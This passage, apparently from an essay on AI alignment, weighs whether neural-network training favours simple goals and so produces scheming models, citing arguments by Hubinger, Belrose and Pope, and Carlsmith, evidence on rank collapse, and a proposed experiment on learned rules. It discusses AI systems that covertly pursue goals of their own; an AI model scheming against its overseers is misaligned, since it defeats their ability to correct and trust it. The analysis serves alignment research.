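In reply, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, argued that one should count the parameter settings that produce each function, not the functions themselves. This count correctly predicts that networks generalise, because most parameter settings produce simple functions. The question about scheming then becomes how many parameter settings would lead to it, rather than how many goals would. Belrose and Pope also object that a network may not contain a separate goal whose simplicity one could assess. Carlsmith likewise lists confusion about goal-directedness among the main ways that thinking about alignment could be wrong.

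The evidence on rank and sparsity doesn't much help either side of the debate over whether training produces schemers. People who argue that it does can't cite the collapse theorems as proof that large models strongly favour simple goals, because the measured collapse is small at the usual settings and doesn't measure goals. Nearly full-rank matrices don't disprove the simplicity premise either, because random networks favour simple functions without any collapse.

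A more informative experiment would train models on data that two rules, one simple and one complicated, fit equally well. Testing each model on inputs where the rules disagree would show which rule it had learned. Repeating this with ordinary weight decay, no decay and spectral decay would show whether lower rank makes models more likely to learn the simpler rule. Even a clear result would apply only to rules that researchers can write down, and a model's goals may not take that form.
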